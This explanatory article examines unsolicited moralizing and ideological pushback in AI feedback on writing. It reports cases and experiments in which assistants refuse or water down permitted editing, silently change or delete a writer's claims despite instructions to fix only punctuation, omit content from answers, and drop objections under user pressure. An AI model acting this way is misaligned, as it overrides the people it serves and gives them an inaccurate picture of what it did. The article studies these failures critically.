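# Unsolicited moralizing and ideological pushback in AI feedback on users' writing

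## What counts as unsolicited moralizing in feedback on writing?

When people ask AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to proofread or tighten their writing, check their facts or test their arguments, the feedback sometimes includes things they didn't request. Unsolicited moralizing is ethical judgment or advice that the user did not ask for and the task does not need. Ideological pushback means arguing against a text's political or moral position, or weakening it, when the user asked for something else. For example, if a user asks an assistant to fix the commas in a column on immigration, adding a closing paragraph about the need for compassion would be moralizing. Softening the column's position would be pushback, even if the assistant also fixed the commas.

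*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use large language models every week, and that many want help with writing. But researchers have seldom studied moralizing in writing feedback directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from related tasks, especially answering political questions, and only partly applies to writing feedback.

### How developers build an assistant

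To build an assistant, developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue an op-ed or a sermon, but it does not reliably follow requests. Developers train it to do so on example conversations, in which it learns to produce only the assistant's answers. In preference training, human or AI raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Developers often do this with a reward model, a second model trained on the comparisons to score answers.

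Some companies also write a document describing how they want the assistant to behave, and use it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) are two long public examples. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic warned when it published the constitution that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

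A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can write its own. System prompts are usually much shorter than the training documents. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Willison put Anthropic's constitution at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for one Claude model.

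These layers make it harder to say which comments are "unsolicited". A school might give its pupils a writing tool and use the system prompt to request comments on respectful language. A pupil who wanted only proofreading did not ask for these comments, but the school did, and the pupil may have no way of knowing that.

### One paragraph, many requests

Take an invented paragraph from an op-ed:

> Rent control is a failed experiment, and our city goverment wants to repeat it. After San Francisco extended its controls in 1994, the affected landlords cut their supply of rental housing by 50 percent. Cap rents and builders stop building. It is wrong to make one group of citizens pay for another group's housing. Only the economic illiterates on our council could vote for this.

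The misspelling is "goverment". The wrong figure is 50 percent; *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) reports a 15 percent reduction. The sentence about builders makes a disputed causal claim, the one about who pays is a value judgment, and the last sentence is an insult.

What an assistant should say about each of these depends on the scope of the request, which can range from correcting spelling to giving a full critique. Human editors have long sold these services separately. *What is Copyediting?* (Venard, 2023) shows the difference between proofreading and copyediting with a sentence that misspells "extension" and puts the US tax deadline on April 16. A proofreader corrects the spelling and might correct the date if they happen to know it, but isn't responsible for checking it. A copyeditor checks the date and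 asks the author whether 16 should be 15.

Editors do not fully agree on what each type of editing includes. Venard counts fact-checking as part of copyediting. Hunter (2020), in *Proofreading or copyediting?*, a checklist from Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP), says copyeditors should query obvious inaccuracies but treats substantial fact-checking as outside the job. Content editors go further than copyeditors and may recommend new text, cuts or a different order. Milne Publishing's *Writing and Style Basics* therefore advises a short conversation beforehand about the type of editing the writer wants, and CIEP's *What is copyediting?* recommends judging the result by whether the text is fit for purpose within the limits of the editor's brief.

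Chat users mostly skip that conversation, typing "proofread this" and pasting their text. Venard remarks that authors, especially self-published ones, often ask for proofreading when they need copyediting, so the most literal reading of a request is not always the right one. Still, whether a comment counts as unsolicited depends mostly on how the request is worded. Three sentences defending rent control would be an intrusion in a proofread, a reasonable part of a critique, and the whole task if the user had typed "argue against this". OpenAI gives the example of a user who declares that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, and counts it as a failure if the assistant declines to persuade.

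Both developers also separate mentioning a problem from fixing it. OpenAI's example is a programmer who asks only for type labels on code that may contain a bug. The assistant should leave the bug in place, pointing it out in a chat but adding no comment if another program will consume the output. Anthropic reasons similarly about prose: a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want changes to its content. By the same reasoning, an assistant may tell the op-ed's writer that 50 looks wrong, but should not change it to 15 without saying so, because the writer may have another source in mind and the assistant may be mistaken.

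### When a comment moralizes

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer et al., 2025) defines a moralization as an argument that invokes moral values to justify a demand or a position. The study covered German debates, newspapers, books and online discussions, not AI feedback, but the definition fits moralizing in feedback well enough. A passage can use moral words without moralizing. Every passage the researchers collected contained at least one word from a list of morality-indicating terms, but in the larger part of their data only 18 percent of passages moralized. For example, a report that researchers gathered data on child poverty only mentions a moral subject, but a complaint that the mayor stays silent on child poverty while championing prestige projects, and that politicians must answer for it, is a moralization because it makes a moral demand.

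In feedback on the op-ed's phrase "economic illiterates", the comment "Undecided readers may stop here" is a prediction about an audience, while "Public debate depends on respect, so consider rewording this" bases a demand on a value. A touchy writer may hear the same reproach in both, and even specialists find the two kinds of comment hard to separate. Two annotators with linguistic training, who decided independently whether a passage contained moralizing, reached an agreement of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but it also means that any count of moralizing answers will include some that a fair-minded reader would classify the other way.

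Moral verdicts can be objectionable even when the user asked for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes people who kept asking an assistant questions like "is this okay" about their spending, dating or careers, and got firm moral verdicts. The study objects that these users handed over their own judgment, but the moralizing was not unsolicited, because they had requested a verdict.

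### Four forms

Added commentary is the easiest form to spot. For example, the assistant corrects "goverment" and then adds a paragraph saying that housing is a complex issue and tenants deserve security. Anthropic's list of unwanted behaviours includes lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance and adding pointless caveats. The extra paragraph mostly just irritates the writer, since it leaves their text intact and is easy to delete.

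A silent edit is a change to what a text claims, made during an edit and not pointed out to the writer. For example, a user asks for a paragraph to be proofread, and "Cap rents and builders stop building" comes back as "Rent caps may discourage some construction". The new sentence is arguably more accurate, but the writer now has a weaker claim under their name and may not know it. Some silent edits have no political direction and come from a preference for smooth phrasing, so a single one is poor evidence of ideology. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that models tend to change the meaning of arguments notably, while human editors preserve it. However, the task was to make the arguments more appropriate, so the request included some softening of tone.

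Detecting unequal criticism of different positions requires paired prompts that are identical except for political side or author. The op-ed's twin would favour rent control and end with "Only the landlords' lackeys on our council could vote against this." If the assistant reproves one insult and lets the other pass, it is treating the writers unequally. The claim about builders is a harder case because the evidence does not support both sides equally. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, counted 16 studies of the effect on construction: 11 found that rent control reduces it, 4 found no effect and 1 found an increase. A free-market think tank published that tally, but it draws on a journal review, Kholodilin's *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024). The tally does not measure the studies' quality. Even so, a twin that read "Cap rents and builders carry on as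 before" would deserve a firmer correction than the original, and giving one would not show bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) separates five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint (by putting their phrasing in scare quotes, for instance), amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing political requests without good reason. OpenAI built these categories for questions put to ChatGPT, and the fourth fits drafts badly. Covering one side may be a fault in an answer to a question, but an op-ed is meant to be one-sided, and an assistant that adds balance while editing damages it.

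The remaining form is refusing the task or doing a weakened version of it. The assistant may decline to edit a paragraph because it contains an insult, or make a passage more diplomatic when the user asked for something punchier. Declining an acceptable request is called over-refusal. With a refusal, the writer at least knows that the assistant didn't do the task. Weakening the task is less visible, and Anthropic treats it as a separate fault when the assistant doesn't tell the user why it did so. When the task is an edit, this fault overlaps with the silent edit.

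### Corrections, craft and flattery

An assistant can still properly disagree with the writer. A material error is a factual mistake the writer would want to know about before publishing, and the 50 percent figure is one. Correcting it weakens the paragraph somewhat, but that doesn't make the correction ideological. What the assistant adds to the correction can be ideological, though. Diamond and colleagues also found that the lost supply raised rents across the city by 5.1 percent, which helps the op-ed, and that covered tenants benefited greatly, which does not. The assistant has done its job once it supplies the right figure, and if it then volunteers only the benefits to tenants, it has begun to argue against the op-ed.

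The size of the error also matters. OpenAI's example of an unnecessary correction is telling a user who loves the state of Massachusetts that it is technically a commonwealth.

Criticism of craft is about whether the text does what its writer wants. The op-ed jumps from a statistic to a moral principle, and an editor of any politics could point that out. Advice to "acknowledge the tenants' side" is harder to classify, because it is standard advice for persuasive writing but also the change that a reader who disagrees would like. Comparing it with feedback on the twin paragraph, which takes the opposite political side, helps distinguish the two. If the advice is about craft, it should appear there just as often, with landlords in place of tenants.

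Sycophancy, the opposite failure from moralizing, is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant that called the op-ed superb and left the 50 percent figure uncorrected would have failed the writer more seriously than one that moralized. OpenAI asks its models to be a "firm sounding board" when users want a critique, and it treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lie.

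### The same paragraph under three requests

| | "Proofread this" | "Check the facts" | "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goverment" | Correct it | A brief mention does no harm | A brief mention does no harm |
| 50 percent | Leave the text, add a one-line query. Disputed: some want corrections of language only | Correct it and give the source | Point it out |
| "builders stop building" | Leave it | Report that most studies find less building, not none. Disputed: how much context to add | Discuss the evidence on both sides |
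| "It is wrong to make..." | Leave it | Leave it: no fact settles it | Test the reasoning. Disputed: whether to take a side |
| "economic illiterates" | Leave it. Disputed: whether to add a short note | Leave it | Discuss its effect on readers. Disputed: whether to object on moral grounds |

Querying the figure during a proofread seems better than staying silent, because a query takes only a few seconds of the writer's time and an error in print can lead to a published correction. However, a writer who has asked for corrections and nothing else has already ruled out such queries.

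The value judgment is awkward under "check the facts" because it contains a factual premise. A checker can confirm that rent control moves income from landlords to tenants, as Kholodilin notes, but can't determine whether that is wrong. Kholodilin says that whether some effects, such as lower inequality, are good or bad is a matter of political values, not economics.

"What do you think?" is the most ambiguous of the three, since the writer may mean the prose or the policy. On policy, Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default, and OpenAI wants moral questions answered with context and, in general, without a stance. Under either rule, an assistant can still present the best reply a supporter of rent control could make, which a columnist sharing a draft usually wants to hear before publication.

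Opinion columns are often rude on purpose, and the writer knows what the words mean, which is a reason to leave the insult alone in a proofread. But a newspaper may have rules about personal attacks, and a colleague who noticed the insult would probably point it out. The writer can use a note about those rules. A note about the importance of civility is moralizing if the writer said "proofread this", though a writer who asked "what do you think?" has arguably invited it.

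## Which cases have been documented?

In the spring of 2022, Google Docs could flag the word "landlords", which appears in the invented op-ed on rent control. Google (2022) announced the feature on 31 March for many of its business and education customers. Some suggestions concerned style, such as wordiness and the passive voice. Others proposed "more inclusive words or phrases" or asked the writer to reconsider a potentially inappropriate word. Google turned them all on by default. A purple underline marked each suggestion, and the writer could accept it, reject it or turn the feature off.

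Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022) describes how the Google Docs feature responded to text that journalists entered. For "landlord", it suggested "property owner" or "proprietor". One editor typed "Motherboard", the name of Vice's technology site, and got a warning that the word might not be inclusive to all readers. When the staff pasted in famous texts, the feature suggested replacing "for all mankind" with "for all humankind" in John F. Kennedy's inaugural address, and "policemen" with "police officers" in the *SCUM Manifesto*, a radical feminist tract. It made no suggestions for an interview in which David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, uses a racial slur and talks about hunting Black people.

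Some of Google Docs' suggestions were bad style advice rather than moralizing, such as replacing Martin Luther King's "fierce urgency" with "intense urgency". Google told Vice that the software learned from millions of common phrases and could pick up human biases from them. The Duke example suggests that it reacted to particular words rather than to a passage's meaning.

The suggestions' political direction is also less clear than the word "inclusive" might lead readers to expect. Vice supported inclusive language in general, but objected from the left that "property owner" flattered landlords, much as "person of means" flatters a billionaire. A conservative would more likely have objected to "humankind". Google paused the rollout on 20 May, saying it wanted to evaluate and improve the feature's performance. The suggestions weren't part of a conversation, so there is no transcript, but Vice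 quotes many of them.

### ChatGPT edits an essay about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 6 February 2023, an author at the website Mind Matters gave it the instruction "Please edit and improve the following essay", followed by the full text of an essay that accused ChatGPT of lying and political bias. According to the essay, ChatGPT had declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but had produced a cheerful one about Joe Biden.

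Mind Matters' *ChatGPT* describes the chatbot's changes to the essay one by one. The essay had opened with about 19 short sentences on how people come to trust a pocket calculator, and ChatGPT replaced them with two general statements about technology. It removed most of the quotations from its own earlier answers, including the Biden poem, and replaced its quoted reasons for refusing the Trump request with a milder paraphrase. It also deleted a section in which the author had repeated another commentator's experiment and got a similar result. It ended the essay with a new sentence advising readers to be aware of the limitations and biases of AI systems.

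The author concluded that ChatGPT had protected itself from criticism. ChatGPT did remove the essay's best evidence by paraphrasing quotations that readers could have checked. But it also cut the passage on calculators, which had nothing to do with its reputation, and kept the claims that AI systems are not neutral and "can lie and contradict themselves". An assistant that was simply bad at editing, and turned every long example into a short generality, would have produced much the same text. The author could have tested the two explanations by submitting a similar essay about another company's product and comparing the cuts.

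The prompt asked ChatGPT to "edit and improve" the essay, which allows far more changes than "proofread" does, and the author granted that editors legitimately tighten prose. Still, most writers wouldn't expect an edit to remove an entire experiment without a note. Mind Matters gives the exact prompt and snippets of the output but no full transcript, so readers can't check what else ChatGPT changed or whether it cut evenly across the essay.

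### Political answers from DeepSeek and Grok

Some of the best-known political interventions by assistants happened outside writing feedback. *An act of erasure* (Taiwan Insight, March 2025) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, answered a question about Taiwan by giving Beijing's position as its own, in the first person plural. The answer looked forward to "the complete reunification of the motherland". When asked who "we" were, DeepSeek named the Chinese government and the Chinese people. ChatGPT and Gemini had described Taiwan's status as complicated and disputed.

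*R1dacted* (2025) describes two kinds of censored answer from R1, a DeepSeek model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 recited the Chinese government's line when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, and refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. It left its reasoning blank both times. Neither request gave R1 a user's text to work on, so these answers can't settle whether it would slip the official position into a translation or an edit, as a writer might reasonably fear.

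*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes something like silent editing, though the model changed its own text, not a user's. The researchers put 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek, which returned an error or an empty answer for only 12. They then compared its written-out reasoning with its final answers. The answers often omitted critical material that appeared in the reasoning, so a user who read only the answer would not have known it was missing. The answers also used more vocabulary typical of state outlets such as the *People's Daily*.

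DeepSeek does not represent all Chinese models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions about China to Chinese, American and other models and found that the Chinese models' answers varied. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, began with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academics.

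In May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed a different political slant. For some hours, it kept raising the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary. Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and brought up farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. SpaceDaily noted that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

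xAI attributed this case to an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to publish its system prompts, change how it reviews them and set up round-the-clock monitoring. A badly chosen line in a proofreading tool's system prompt could cause the same problem.

The public posts served as a transcript until someone deleted many of them. When a user asked Grok about the deletions, it said the reason was unclear and guessed that X's moderation policies "likely" played a role. Assistants generally have no record of why they produced an earlier answer, so an assistant's confession or excuse deserves little weight when a user posts it as proof of what went wrong.

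### A scene in a story and a message about a dating site

In September 2025 a blogger who used several assistants to draft fiction posted a short exchange with Claude under the title *Claude AI the manipulative writing partner*. In the scene, a man threatens a woman with a sword. The writer asked Claude to have him slash her clothing again, explaining that this would show how much power he had over her. Claude said it would "prefer not to" because more torn clothing could make the scene feel gratuitous. It suggested four other ways to show his power, including pointing the sword closer to her throat.

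The writer objected that a tool should state its limits openly and not try to talk people into writing something else. Claude apologised, agreed and made the change.

The exchange is online, so readers can compare it with the blogger's description. Claude declined in its first sentence and gave a reason, though the blogger found it less transparent than ChatGPT, which in the blogger's experience simply said it could not help. Claude did not say whether a rule required the refusal, and apparently none did, because it wrote the passage one message later. "Gratuitous" can be a judgment of craft or of morals. The alternatives suggest that the sexual element was the problem, since Claude was willing to make the scene more violent.

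Claude's quick reversal may have corrected an objection to an acceptable request, which would make its first answer over-refusal. Or Claude may have had a fair point and dropped it because the user was annoyed, which would be sycophancy. The blogger had already explained the purpose of the scene in the first request, so the second message added pressure but hardly any new information. The blogger proposed that Claude ask whether the change fits the tone of the scene so far and then write it anyway, which seems better than either of Claude's answers. The blogger asked for new text, not feedback, but a writer who asks an assistant to revise a chapter could easily meet the same behaviour.

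A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, describes an argument with ChatGPT that lasted more than an hour. The user had asked it to draft something connected with a dating website, which the user suspected of using automated tactics to keep people engaged. By the user's account, ChatGPT inserted its own opinions about what the user should and should not say. The user was waiting to speak to a doctor about a medical concern at the time, and described anger and anxiety over what should have been a brief task. In the post, the user asks that ChatGPT follow instructions in routine drafting, editing, rewriting and translation.

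The complaint is believable, partly because OpenAI has admitted that one of its models, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be preachy. But the post includes neither the user's request nor any of the answers, so readers can't judge whether ChatGPT's objections were reasonable. If the user wanted a polite message to cancel a subscription, advice on what to say was an intrusion. If the draft accused the company of running fake profiles, a one-line warning that the accusation needed evidence would have been useful. Neither possibility excuses an hour of argument, though the user also kept it going. The post doesn't show what ChatGPT was still objecting to by the end.

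### Gemini and Ann Coulter's punctuation

The clearest report of a silent edit comes from Ann Coulter, an American conservative columnist known for deliberately offensive humour. Coulter (2026) says in *The Secret’s Out* that she wanted an assistant to catch missing commas, so she told Google's Gemini, "Correct the punctuation without changing any of the language."

She reports that Gemini cut sentences without telling her, and prints three passages from one column with the changes marked. In the first, Gemini removed a sentence about Pakistanis and rape gangs in Britain. In the second, it removed a parenthetical remark on black Britons' share of convicted killers. In the third, it replaced her joke that California's state symbol is "a passed-out homeless guy in buttless chaps" with a statement that the state's symbols "are often associated with progressive trends".

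The California joke is the best evidence of the three. Assistants sometimes drop sentences from a long text by accident, so a missing line doesn't prove much, but an accidental omission would not add a bland replacement. Whatever the cause, Gemini's new sentence changed an insult into something close to a compliment, under Coulter's name and against her instruction.

An editor who objects to a passage tells the writer, who can then argue, rewrite or go elsewhere. Many editors would refuse to print those lines, and a reader may think the column is better without them. Some of the factual claims may also deserve checking, but for that Gemini only needed to add a short query beside the corrected punctuation.

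Coulter also complains that Gemini capitalised "Black" and put "white" in lower case. This is weaker evidence of ideology in the model, because the Associated Press and many American newspapers follow the same rule, and the model could have learned it as ordinary style from training on journalism. The change still broke her instruction if she had written the words differently.

Gemini refused outright to punctuate another column for Coulter, replying that it did not support formatting text with "derogatory generalizations and discriminatory claims" about racial, ethnic or religious groups. She then replaced "white" with "secular", "Latin American" with "Icelandic", "Muslims" with "Canadians" and "immigration" with "tariffs", and Gemini punctuated the column.

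Her swap, which resembles a test with paired prompts, shows that the refusal depended on those words, but not that Gemini treats conservatives worse than progressives. A refusal rule about racial and religious groups would presumably stop applying once she removed the groups. To compare how Gemini treats the two sides, she would have needed a left-wing column that was equally harsh about, for example, white evangelicals.

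She also says that Grok "simply refuses to punctuate columns", but she quotes nothing from it, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with her opinions. For Gemini, she gives her instruction, the excerpts and part of the refusal, but no full transcript or model version. The original columns are public. Her excerpts are therefore stronger evidence than the forum post, but weaker than a complete before-and-after text, because she chose which changes to print. If Gemini also cut harmless sentences that she left out, its edits would look less political.

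In 2022, Vice mocked Google Docs for underlining words that the writer was free to keep, and argued that people should be able to write something racist there without an algorithm cleaning it up. By Coulter's account, another Google tool cleaned up text four years later without underlining it.

### How far individual reports go

Assistants sometimes remove or soften what a writer said when editing a text, decline to work on a text because of its content, or steer a writer away from a legitimate request. There is at least one genuine example of each, which is enough to show that the behaviour occurs. The evidence that assistants add commentary to writing feedback is weaker, because the forum user posted no transcript and Grok's remarks on South Africa were answers to ordinary questions rather than requests for feedback.

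Posted complaints alone don't show how often this happens, because people post the answers that annoyed them and hardly anyone posts an uneventful proofread. With a billion users, even a very rare fault produces a steady supply of complaints. If assistants handled 100 million editing requests a week and lectured the writer in one of every 100,000, that would irritate 1,000 writers a week, enough to fill a forum. A forum would also fill up if the fault occurred in one edit out of ten.

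Cases are harder to judge when the prompt is missing. A change that would be unacceptable after "fix the commas" may be what the user asked for with "make this suitable for a general audience". Even a visible prompt may not fully explain the response, since many assistants also use earlier messages, saved preferences and a system prompt. Companies also replace their models so often that a complaint from 2023 is poor evidence of how an assistant behaves in late 2026.

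Whether a model moralizes also depends partly on chance. A language model usually picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often, so the same request can produce a lecture in one attempt and a clean edit in another. If a model lectures in one attempt out of five, a sceptic who tries the prompt once will miss the problem 80 percent of the time, and one who tries it ten times will still miss it about 11 percent of the time.

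Randomness is especially misleading when people compare political sides. Suppose a model lectures conservative and progressive writers equally often, in 30 percent of edits. If someone submits one draft from each side, there is a 21 percent chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the model lectures only the conservative writer, and the same chance that it lectures only the progressive one. About two in five such comparisons would therefore look like political bias in a model that has none, and the people who get these results are the ones likely to post them.

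The Grok incident does not have this problem. Within the same few hours, many users asked about unrelated things and all got replies about South Africa. Coincidence could not plausibly explain this, and xAI then confirmed a common cause. Single writers rarely have such evidence, but they can provide more than one screenshot by posting the exact prompt, the complete text before and after, and the model's name, and by repeating the request in fresh conversations. Coulter would have learned much more about Gemini's politics by running her punctuation request ten times on her own column and ten times on an equally rude left-wing column.

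## Do assistants change the argument when asked only to edit?

Controlled experiments avoid most of the problems with individual complaints, because researchers can give the same essays to several models and publish the exact instructions. The main experiment on editing is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, and its results depend heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked models to revise or rewrite an essay, the models changed its content far more than its author did. When they asked models to revise the grammar, the changes were much smaller, though at least one reversed a writer's reasoning.

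These results are direct evidence about editing. Some other experiments in this section had models draft an opinion from scratch or suggest a writer's next words, so they are weaker evidence about proofreading.

### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

The essays come from ArgRewrite-v2, a collection from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Eighty-six university students each wrote an op-ed for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on everything from word choice to evidence, and the students then revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own. They tried five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand the essay. They ran each instruction with and without the expert's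 comments.

The researchers measured changes in meaning with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The distance between an essay's numbers before and after revision shows roughly how much its content changed. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models' general revisions moved the essays further and all in much the same direction, to a region that contained no human essay.

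The models also replaced more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a scale where 0 means identical word use, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku's general revisions, which altered the meaning least, averaged 0.476. The models' general revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which made the essays less personal.

Emotional language increased too. The researchers counted words that a standard list links to particular emotions. In the general revisions, positive words rose by 37 to 54 percent, words linked to trust by 17 to 53 percent, and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. The students typically changed each category by less than 5 percent. These counts ignore context, so "safe" is counted even in a sentence denying that self-driving cars are safe.

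The paper also concludes that large shifts persist when models make only minimal edits, but the prompt for that condition was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That is a request for a rewrite, and a human editor would also change more than punctuation in response. The models' "minimal" revisions with expert comments averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 on the vocabulary scale, which is more than Claude's general revisions.

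The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is much closer to what people ask of a proofreader. Without the expert's comments, Gemini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039, about a ninth of the 0.347 shift measured with the same embedding model under the "rewrite" prompt. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved them by 0.051, about a fifth of its 0.240 shift under "rewrite".

The models' grammar edits changed the text more when the expert's comments were included. Measured with a second embedding model, which gives different numbers, the shift rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. This is probably because many comments concerned claims and evidence, so the models were told both to fix the grammar and to improve the argument. Someone who pastes in a teacher's notes and types "fix the grammar" gives the same conflicting instructions.

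A small average shift in embeddings does not prove that every claim survived, because deleting a "not" reverses a sentence but may barely change the essay's embedding. The edited sentences are better evidence of whether the argument changed.

### How the drawbacks disappeared

One student's opening paragraph set out both sides of the debate over self-driving cars. On the negative side, it said that the cars would not eliminate accidents, that people would need time to learn the technology, that other industries would lose profits, and that the cars could face decisions they weren't equipped to make. The student then concluded that the benefits were greater.

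When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the student's list of the benefits of self-driving cars but replaced all four drawbacks with a statement that the technology was imperfect and would need "rigorous development and regulation". It also strengthened the ending by calling continued investment "the responsible course". The student already favoured self-driving cars, so the revision did not change the essay's position, but readers could no longer see what the objections were. An editor might reasonably suggest cutting the drawbacks to make the paragraph more forceful, but the writer should get to decide.

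The grammar example is more serious, because the request did not allow changes of substance. Another student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude 3.5 Haiku returned "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion that America is not ready, so the sentence contradicts itself. The model also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

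This edit made the text more optimistic about the technology, but it looks more like a mistake than advocacy, since a competent advocate would have changed the conclusion too. The revision also mentions production costs, which were not in the original passage and which the model may have taken from the expert's comments. A student who trusted the words "revised for grammar" would have submitted an argument that made no sense.

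In a third example, Gemini expanded a chatty introduction that compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. It removed the film reference and ended the new paragraph by saying that the cars present "a complex dual potential". An expansion allows new material, but this one replaced the writer's joke with a cautious both-sides sentence.

The paper does not report how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different conclusion. Its examples show that this happens, even in a grammar edit, but not how often.

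### Does a narrower instruction prevent silent edits?

A narrower instruction reduces unnecessary changes but does not eliminate them, and it makes models miss more real errors. The best evidence comes from research on grammar correction. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models without limits on their edits routinely mix necessary corrections with changes that are a matter of taste.

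*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt on seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The plain prompt asked the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The narrower one asked for "MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and banned paraphrasing, smoother phrasing and changes of style.

The researchers compared the models' edits with a set of reference corrections. Under the plain prompt, often fewer than 45 percent of a model's changes matched the reference. The narrower prompt raised that figure from 45 to 56 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, but it lowered the share of reference corrections the model made from 47 to 28 percent. That share fell by 6 to 22 percentage points across the seven models.

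Most unnecessary changes in such tests are synonym swaps and polishing, not political edits, and a harmless synonym counts as the same kind of mistake as a softened claim. Still, a model that makes fewer unnecessary changes has fewer chances to make a harmful one.

Better prompts recovered some of the lost performance. Adding eight worked examples helped most models find more errors again, and putting several sentences into one request made models edit less. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a combined measure that penalises unnecessary changes more heavily than missed errors, compared with 78.70 for the best single model trained specially for the task. Ordinary users don't write such elaborate prompts, but a company selling a proofreading tool could.

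Another remedy is to run the same correction several times and keep only the edits that recur. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found this effective. Suppose a model makes one needless change in 20 percent of runs and fixes one typo in 90 percent. If an edit must appear in at least three of five runs, the needless change survives about 6 percent of the time and the typo fix survives about 99 percent of the time. Voting works well against random rewording, but it would not stop a model that softened the same sentence nearly every time.

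OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule against unrequested changes to a user's text. Coulter gave Gemini a very narrow instruction, but by her account it still replaced her joke. A writer who cares about the wording should therefore compare the two versions with software that marks every difference, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on the model's summary of its changes.

### Ideology or house style?

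A model with a political agenda would edit texts differently depending on which side they took, while one with a house style would push them all towards the same kind of prose. The essays on self-driving cars all concern one topic, so they cannot fully separate these explanations. The researchers read the shared direction of the models' edits as support for self-driving cars, but a habit of writing upbeat conclusions could produce the same result.

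The main evidence for a pull towards neutrality is the same paper's study of 100 people in the United States, who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 people access to GPT-4o mini and had the other 45 write without it. Of the 55, 27 relied on the model heavily and 28 used it lightly or not at all. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without the model, about 51 in 100 would be neutral with heavy use.

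One weakness of this comparison is that participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how much to use it, and someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. Many heavy users may also never have told the chatbot what they thought, so it would have had no position to soften. Light users' essays resembled those of people without access. Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

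*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) provides evidence that models do not simply make prose more positive. Six models were asked to improve argumentative texts, including the ArgRewrite essays, and the results were measured in 57 ways. Two models produced barely legible text, so the findings rest on the other four, all older open-weight models. The English texts became more negative in tone, while a set of short German texts became more positive. This may be consistent with the car essays, where positive and negative words both increased. Together, the two studies suggest that models make arguments more emphatic rather than just more positive.

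CLEAR also helps explain how an edit can lose content without any obvious deletion. The models shortened the longer texts by about 5 to 37 percent on average and used longer words. The largest model, a version of Llama 3.1, merged sentences between five and eight times per ArgRewrite essay but deleted less than one sentence. Merging sentences can easily drop a qualification, and the writer may not notice because every topic is still there. The rewritten texts also scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence, though language models gave those scores.

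An experiment on drafting gives further evidence that models don't always soften a position. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write short arguments about 112 debatable propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". Each argument had to express one of five assigned positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and picked the position it seemed to express. With the standard prompts, no model's picks matched the assigned positions more than 70 percent of the time.

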